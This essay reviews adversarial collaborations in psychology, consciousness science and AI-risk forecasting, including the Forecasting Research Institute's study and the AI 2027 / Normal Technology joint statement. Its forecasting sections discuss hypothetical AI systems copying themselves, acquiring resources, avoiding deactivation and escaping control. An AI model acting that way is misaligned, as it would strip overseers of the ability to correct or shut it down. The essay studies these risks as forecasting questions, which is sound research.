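Nobody had predicted that the extra categories would matter so much. If the two men had worked separately, Hertwig might have published only the second experiment and Kahneman only the third, and each experiment would have seemed to refute the other. Both men had expected the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" to remove the error, but in the first experiment it did not.

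Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed at the end. Kahneman wrote that the second experiment had completely surprised him, but that the first and third had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation. Hertwig granted that ambiguous wording had mattered less in those two experiments, but thought it too early to rule it out. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated the comparison with 1,032 people. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a catalogue entry on the 2001 study, lists the outcome as mixed. The conjunction error appeared again for Linda, with no support for Hertwig's explanation, but did not appear for a second character, James.

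### A test of two theories of consciousness

According to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a 2022 review listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain. Supporters of each theory have mostly gathered evidence for it separately. The Cogitate Consortium brought together proponents of two prominent theories and researchers who favoured neither.

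Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network of brain areas, especially the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, suddenly amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information across the brain. Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts could do. Its proponents measure this power with a quantity called phi, which they expect to be highest towards the back of the cortex.

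*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) described two planned experiments and the predictions that both sides had endorsed. It also specified in advance which results would support a theory, which would count against it, and which would only challenge it because the measurements might be at fault.

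*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the first experiment. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot two particular pictures, so the researchers could compare pictures that mattered for the task with pictures that didn't. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI, recorded magnetic signals from the brains of another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 people with epilepsy. At least two laboratories used each method, and the theories' proponents took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

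| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about the picture? | Mainly the back of the cortex, with nothing to gain from adding prefrontal signals | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both regions distinguished faces from objects. Only the back clearly showed which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the person sees the picture | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active throughout. No prefrontal site showed both bursts as predicted |
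| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for the whole experience | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither side. A second, exploratory measure favoured the workspace theory |

The workspace theory's worst failure was its prediction that the prefrontal cortex would respond when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when the picture appeared, but none showed both responses. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the same analysis found the pattern in visual areas.

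IIT passed the test of duration, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. Its main failure was that the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation it predicted. A defender can reasonably point out that only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas where they looked for it, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Electrode coverage less easily explains why information about which way a face was turned faded from the back of the cortex after about half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen.

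### How the theories' defenders responded

Proponents of each theory wrote their own interpretation to accompany the *Nature* paper, so readers had three accounts of the same data. The consortium invited them to weigh the evidence for themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact and that workspace proponents have published their own reading.

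In the plan, Melloni and colleagues wrote that the workspace theory predicts a second burst when a picture disappears "if this offset is consciously detected", so a defender could argue that participants did not notice the disappearance. Ferrante and colleagues considered the change to a blank screen an obvious change in experience. They are probably right, but the two sides could have agreed beforehand on a way to check whether participants noticed it.

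They also concede that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test. The experiment tested predictions by each theory's proponents about where and when consciousness would show up in the brain. An IIT proponent could accept every result, revise the list of brain areas, and keep phi.

Some of the harshest criticism came from outside the collaboration. After the consortium announced its first results in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading theory with experimental support, and argued that the experiments had tested predictions barely connected to its central ideas. The second complaint is largely fair. But "pseudoscience" is a strange word for a theory whose proponents had just publicly committed to predictions that could fail, one of which did. The letter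 also shows a limit of adversarial collaboration, which commits only its participants.

The project timeline on the consortium's website has entries from May 2021 to April 2025. The *Nature* paper has 41 authors. Neither side gave up its theory, but both were willing to continue. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include proponents of both theories, describes planned tests in monkeys and mice.

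### Political ideology and rigid beliefs

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals. Some say they do, others expect no difference, and a third group expects the most rigidity at both extremes. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) included supporters of all three views.

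They began by listing 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. Any of the adversaries could reject a measure as flawed or biased, and the only measure left was how far people change a belief after seeing evidence for it. Participants rated the accuracy of a claim, such as that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents. They then read supporting evidence from a university and rated the claim again. Each claim had a counterpart that favoured the other party. A moderator with no first-authored papers supporting any of the three views analysed the data.

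Across two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans, the differences were very small. In the first, liberals moved 20.4 points towards the evidence on average and conservatives 17.7, on a scale that allowed shifts of up to 100 points in either direction. In the second, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8 points. In the combined data, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more conservative than average moved at most about one point less than average. People one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less. People's opinions on specific issues such as abortion did not reliably predict how much they changed their minds.

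The whole team agreed on these numbers and agreed that they were too small to be of much practical use. The team did not declare a winner, and expected supporters of each of the first two views to claim the numbers as reasonably strong support. The difference between conservatives and liberals ran in the same direction in both studies, as the first group had predicted, and was close to zero, as the second group had predicted.

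The adversaries had chosen not to specify the smallest difference that would matter, partly because earlier research offered no clear benchmark. The second group would have won if they had agreed beforehand to ignore anything under two points per standard deviation, and the first would have won if they had agreed to count any consistent difference. The Cogitate researchers avoided this particular problem by writing down what would count as a pass or a failure.

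Agreeing on a single measure also had a drawback, because someone who believes that conservatives are more rigid can say that the difference shows up in one of the 43 measures the team discarded. Bowes and colleagues accept that their results apply only to the measure they kept, and suggest studying when and where ideology makes people rigid instead of asking which side is more rigid.

### Help from language models

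Much of the early work in these projects is finding out what the two sides disagree about. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave part of this work to large language models in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The two sides disputed why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live.

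The models extracted the competing claims, organised them and suggested initial designs for experiments. The researchers refined these into two preregistered experiments that varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants generally overestimated the minority's share, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

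This is a better outcome than most adversarial collaborations report, but the AI may not be the reason. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, and a clear result might have brought the camps together without the AI. Extracting claims would be especially useful for an alignment agenda spread over forty posts, as long as its proponent checked the list.

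### What participants thought of it

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 researchers from 18 projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. All 29 came from projects that were published or close to publication, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the answers probably make adversarial collaboration look better than it is. Tetlock and Clark also promote the method, and both worked on the rigidity and minority-salience studies.

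Most participants found the collaboration harder than their usual projects, mainly because they had to argue about definitions and methods before they could begin. Most also thought the result was better than their other research, and none thought it was worse. Serious personal conflict was rare. Twenty-seven of the 29 participants would do it again, though nine of those would want the right opponent or question.

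The answers about changing beliefs are less encouraging. About 34 per cent of respondents said that someone had changed their mind, 24 per cent said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. The question asked about either side, so some who said yes may have meant only their opponent. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind completely, but thought the results had not justified a complete change, since they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

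If the arbiter is right, a collaboration can improve a debate without either side changing its position, because both end up making narrower claims. One participant said that people rarely change their minds but "just open them a little wider".

### Which alignment claims could be tested this way

An adversarial collaboration can work only if both sides accept that a feasible test bears on their theory. Some claims in alignment agendas meet this condition, such as the assumption behind Christiano's amplification proposal that people who each have little time can solve hard problems by dividing them up. Both Christiano and Yudkowsky considered this assumption important.

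Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky gave 100 calculus problems to relays of people who had never studied calculus, with each person working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. Christiano might predict that the relays would solve at least 60 problems and Yudkowsky fewer than 20, and they could agree to treat anything in between as inconclusive. (All these numbers are invented.) They would also have to decide how to score a relay that got the right answer by following rules nobody in it understood, a possibility Yudkowsky raised in his critique. A low score would weaken Christiano's proposal, while a high one would answer the objection being tested but not Yudkowsky's separate worry about whether AI copies of good people would stay good.

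The dispute between Turner and Soares about diamonds doesn't meet the condition. They disagreed about whether an AI with a strong desire for diamonds would keep it after reflecting on its own values. Researchers could train a model to collect diamonds in a game and then ask it to reconsider its goals. If it kept collecting them, Soares could say it wasn't capable of the kind of reflection he meant. If it stopped, Turner could say its desire had never been strong enough. Either reply would be reasonable, because they haven't agreed how to recognise a strong desire or real reflection in a model.

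They could start by looking for definitions both accept, as the ideology researchers did when they cut 44 measures to one. If they found none, they could still write down and compare their forecasts, which is how the Forecasting Research Institute approached a dispute about AI risk.

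## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk by the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity this century. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. By the end, each side could state most of the other's main arguments, but their forecasts remained far apart.

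### The tournament before it

The study followed a tournament that the institute ran in 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. Some were experts on a particular risk, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The rules encouraged them to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

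Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to shared estimates. The two groups didn't converge on most risks, and they differed most over AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months split with a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant partly blamed himself, because he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten smart people might see recent AI progress as hype, and he arrived unprepared to argue with them.

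### Eight weeks of discussion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute gave a smaller group more time and support. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to forecast more than 10 per cent. It recruited them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

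The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Participants from both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls.

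The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. If those figures are typical, the participants spent about 1,200 hours on it in total.

Participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

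| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now expected AI to take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and one gave no reason. Most of the change in the concerned group's forecasts therefore came from the news or from causes unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

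Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so the changes do not show that they became more worried as a group.

### How the researchers scored a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers, the researchers calculated how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

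Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by both how likely the event was and how far it would change someone's mind. For example, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 1.3 per cent if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the sceptics thought this so unlikely that the question scored close to zero.

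The first score, the value of information, measures how far a person expects their own forecast to move. Call the current forecast *p*, the chance of the event *c*, and the forecasts after a yes and a no *p*₁ and *p*₀. Then:

value of information = *c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

where D(*r*, *p*) = *r* log(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))

D measures the distance between an old forecast and a new one. Because it uses logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is not negligible, which matters when half the participants' forecasts are near zero.

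In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. She sees a 35 per cent chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28 per cent if this happened and lower it to 15.7 per cent if it didn't. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0080 for a yes and 0.0027 for a no, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. An oracle that told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale. Her question is worth about 2 per cent as much, close to the scores of the concerned group's best questions.

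The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people would expect to be after learning the answer. It begins with what each of them would gain in forecasting accuracy by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. For forecasts *p* and *q*, the two gains add up to:

disagreement = (*p* − *q*) × (log odds of *p* − log odds of *q*)

The value of discrimination is two people's current disagreement minus their average disagreement after a yes or no answer. If it's negative, the answer would probably increase their disagreement.

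### Why one of the best cruxes closed so little of the gap

The best crux by this measure was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, this question was the most unifying for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

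The researchers illustrated it with a typical pair, using the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave a yes a 15 per cent chance, and Yael gave it 31.5 per cent. The last column uses natural logarithms.

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.135 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.603 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.923 |

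To average the last two rows, the researchers needed a single probability of a yes answer, so they took the geometric mean of Blake's odds and Yael's, which gives 22.17 per cent. The average disagreement afterwards is 0.2217 × 1.603 + 0.7783 × 0.923, or about 1.074, a little over 5 per cent less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a reduction of about 1.2 points in the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point.

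If METR did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before. The answer would bring their views closer only if nothing alarming happened by 2030 and Yael became less worried.

The reduction is small because Yael's 22.9 per cent is already the average of what she would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The same is true of Blake's forecast. If they agreed on the chance of a yes, the average gap afterwards would be the same as it is now, so an answer can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about that chance.

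In another pair, Flint, a sceptic, gave METR's finding a 1 per cent chance and Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55 per cent. Answering the same question would remove about 23 per cent of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a nearly perfect crux for two imaginary people. One gives extinction a 1 per cent chance and the other 40 per cent, but both would say 90 per cent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 per cent if it didn't. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether that growth will happen.

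The real participants disagreed mostly about what events would mean. If METR found that a model had the three abilities, Yael's forecast would rise by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02. James, another sceptic, explained that a model might only barely have these abilities and might not have the goal of harming anyone, and that the discovery would probably prompt people to build better safeguards.

The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect to move. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can consistently expect at most a 10 per cent chance of later raising that forecast to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. And the questions covered only the first seven of the 77 years to 2100.

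Some popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their forecast if the American economy grew by 4 per cent a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them. Participants also disagreed about how their forecasts should change if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Yudkowsky and Christiano had also tried to find a bet on economic growth. This split suggests that the outcome of such a bet might have settled less than they hoped.

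These scores depend on people knowing how they would react to events, which there is reason to doubt. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet a few then lowered them substantially because policymakers were paying attention. When the concerned group spent an hour instead of ten minutes on the question about escalating AI attacks, its median forecast assuming a yes answer fell from 37 to 17 per cent. With only 22 participants, many of the rankings could also be due to chance.

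### How well the groups summarised each other

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Their main evidence was a survey at the end of the project that asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The researchers grouped the answers by topic and compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with the arguments its opponents gave for that view.

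The lists overlap a good deal. Both groups reported that sceptics doubt theoretical arguments and think it would be very hard to kill everyone. Both also reported that concerned people think alignment is difficult, AI is progressing quickly and competition will make companies careless. Blake wrote in character, as one would in an ideological Turing test, complaining about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" on behalf of the people he disagreed with.

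Nobody ran an ideological Turing test. The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether that group understood their arguments. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied or worse. Some added that the other side had misunderstood them.

The first argument on the concerned group's list was that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and some of them seem unlikely. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that this argument was missing from the list of what sceptics thought the concerned group believed.

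The omission is less serious than it sounds. The heading is based on a single survey answer, from Yael, and its position on the list doesn't show that it was the group's favourite argument. Blake had also heard the idea from Wesley, a concerned participant, during a call. Still, the argument is important because it reverses the sceptics' main argument, which is that many things must go wrong before everyone dies.

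In a hypothetical example, a sceptic who thinks extinction requires four separate failures, each 30 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened, estimates a 0.8 per cent chance of extinction. A concerned person who thinks survival requires three separate successes, each 90 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened, estimates a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both calculations are reasonable, but they differ in which outcome they treat as needing explanation. Neither person can find the other's mistake by checking the individual probabilities.

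The concerned group's summary of the sceptics' views also had gaps. The sceptics' own list included doubts that AI would want to harm large numbers of people, and the claim that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous. Neither appears in the headings of the concerned group's version, though a few individual answers touch on them. Timing was one of the largest differences between the groups.

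The institute could easily have checked all this by sending each group the other's list and asking what was missing. The result would have been close to a proponent-endorsed summary, produced while all 22 people were still available.

### Explanations for the lasting disagreement

The study is fairly good evidence against Alexander's explanation. Eighty hours is far more than most critics spend on a view they reject, and the sceptics also had reading, expert sessions and regular calls. The study is weaker evidence about the concerned group, whose members spent less than half as long. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach than the kind needed to write a good summary.

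The choice of participants probably made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament meant to reward persuasion and still gave forecasts below 1 per cent, so people who were easier to persuade may have been excluded before the study began. The institute also chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly. The study therefore measured how far committed opponents moved, and undecided readers given the same arguments might have moved much more.

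Different expectations about timing explain a large part of the gap. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software.

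The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The table gives each group's median forecast for when AI would first cause one of them.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

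The two groups nearly agree about the risk over the next thousand years. One sceptic said that a 1 per cent risk was already high, and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. A critic who called these sceptics complacent would be attacking a straw man. But nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, so the agreement in the last row is weak evidence that the two groups share a view of AI.

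Rosenberg and colleagues also found a difference in worldview. Concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics preferred to start from how slowly the world usually changes. Readers of the summary disagreed about what this meant. One asked whether the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, because if not, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue, whatever kind of argument they prefer.

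A third reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that when such an argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, its supporters should take that as a strong warning. The same reader thought people in AI safety had more reason to be biased, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising their risk estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent. This is a fair challenge, but the forecasting records mostly come from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, so they are limited evidence of skill at judging arguments about the rest of the century.

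Group loyalty is the hardest explanation to test. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether, in 2030, the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five alignment researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. The five included Christiano, Soares and Ngo.

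If the researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 6 per cent, and the median sceptic would not change theirs. The question was therefore expected to increase disagreement by about 10 per cent for a typical pair.

Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to come from treating a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than from loyalty, and one sceptic's answer supports them. Gus said the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds, and that it would depend on their reasons. He distrusted how they reason, which is closer to the difference in worldview than to loyalty.

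### Evidence since 2023

Most of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030. A crux can resolve as "yes" before its deadline but can't resolve as "no" until the deadline passes, and for Blake and Yael only a "no" would narrow the gap. The wording of the cruxes may also cause problems. One reader of the LessWrong version of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the others, because the task would take a team of human engineers.

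The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results from the 2022 tournament, where the sceptics were recruited. When it was published, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that recent trends would continue.

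Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four measures of AI ability, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent from the experts. One of the four measures was the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad that Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet on. The superforecasters gave the 2025 result a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent, close to Christiano's 8 per cent.

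These errors count somewhat against the sceptics' assumption that AI will develop slowly, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI will be dangerous. Across the whole tournament, the institute found no meaningful correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimate of long-term risk, so neither side can yet use its record to settle the argument.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey of a separate, larger panel. Panelists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both in mid-2025 and nine months later, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups shrank by about half without an organised debate, probably because both had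 been watching the same events. Because the panel was separate, these results do not show what the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration now believe.

People can expect AI to matter more without expecting a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median expert gave 62 per cent. The median expert put the chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. These experts were not chosen for being worried, which may be why they and the superforecasters seem less opposed than the 2023 groups did.

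### From risk estimates to research agendas

Blake and Yael argued about how dangerous AI is, not about whether a particular line of research would make it safer. No proponent was defending an agenda, so nobody could settle a dispute by explaining what an agenda's author had meant.

Two of the cruxes concerned alignment research. The first was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it accepted. The second was whether there would be a language model that never described violence, whatever anyone typed, and still performed well at other tasks. Redwood Research attempted a similar project, but this crux also required a sound theoretical reason to trust the model. Success would lower the median concerned participant's forecast to 2 per cent in the first case and 8 per cent in the second, while the median sceptic's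 would stay at 0.1 per cent in both.

A critic who thinks the danger is small can therefore agree that an agenda would work and still see little reason to fund it, while one who shares the proponent's fears may reject it because she thinks it will fail. Critics should say which objection they are making, since an experiment showing that the agenda works would not answer the objection that the danger is small.

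The scoring method could help a proponent and a critic choose that experiment. For example, a proponent might give her agenda a 60 per cent chance of working, while a critic gives it 10 per cent. She thinks a planned experiment is 80 per cent likely to succeed, and he thinks it is 10 per cent likely. If it succeeded, both would put the agenda's chances at 70 per cent. If it failed, she would put them at 20 per cent and he at about 3 per cent. Success would therefore end their disagreement, and failure would cut it from 50 percentage points to about 17. If they had both expected the experiment to succeed, and disagreed only about what success would prove, they could expect to be just as far apart afterwards.

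## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study found few events before 2030 that would settle their argument. In 2025, the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams looked for near-term disagreements, likewise found very few, and published a list of what they agreed on instead.

### Two forecasts and their caricatures

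In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group in California, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. Its authors include Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group. They expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI does the research. Lifland said in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50) that the group had seen no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

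Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" the same month. They expect AI to raise economic growth gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because businesses take a long time to adopt new technology and make it reliable. They think AI could eventually automate most mental work, as machines took over most physical work, but that people would still have plenty to do, including controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

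Both positions are easy to caricature. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) described *AI 2027* as predicting that AI would beat humans at virtually every task within two years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen considered 2027 plausible, but when they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, but readers who see the word "normal" may assume they think AI is unimportant.

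The two groups had already argued in print. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe by controlling it, without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their view, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find.

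### How they wrote it

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, held a two-day workshop at which Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement from his conversations with both groups, and the others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Clara Collier edited it for the magazine Asterisk. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 12 November and lists 11 points of agreement. It includes no figure for the hours spent on it.

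Carlini's part in this is worth copying because neither group had to write the first description of its opponents or wait for a critic to send one. The finished text also describes each group's position on the points where they differ, in words that both groups accepted, so it contains a pair of endorsed summaries. It doesn't show that either group could have written the other's summary unaided.

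Much of the statement depends on "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which the authors define as AI systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. The table shows the main disagreements that remained.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen |
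|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI arise? | Through feedback from use in the real world, which limits the pace | More likely than not within a decade, as companies automate AI research |
| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks such as booking a flight? | Probably much later than ten years from now | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten |
| Can people control very capable AI without aligning it? | Alignment helps, but other safeguards will also help manage the effects | Other safeguards will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman |
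| What happens if AI improves itself? | Bottlenecks outside the laboratory prevent superintelligence | Capabilities grow explosively |

### Real overlap and loose wording

The agreement about timing is weaker than it looks. Both groups expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. By then Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, so Kokotajlo must have thought an earlier arrival only somewhat less likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. Someone who gives strong AGI a 45 per cent chance of arriving before 2029 can sign a sentence containing "probably not", and so can someone who gives it 2 per cent. (Both figures are invented.)

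Kokotajlo could hardly have signed that sentence in April, when his median was 2028. He and his colleagues attributed their later dates to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and did not credit their conversations with Narayanan and Kapoor.

The claim that AI will be "at least" as important as the internet is looser still, because it sets no upper limit. It would be true whether AI changes how people shop and bank or replaces humanity. Another heading, that AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems, is broader than the text below it, which covers only current AI. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* authors add that people might reasonably give a system such responsibilities once they have rigorous evidence that it is safe.

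Both groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore human experts on every capability benchmark, or standard test of AI ability, in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Few people who expected AI to stall soon would have signed even this cautious claim. The groups disagreed about what such scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other group also sees a gap between scores and usefulness, but thinks some benchmarks are important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. Like Blake and Yael in the forecasting study, the two groups could see the same results and still disagree.

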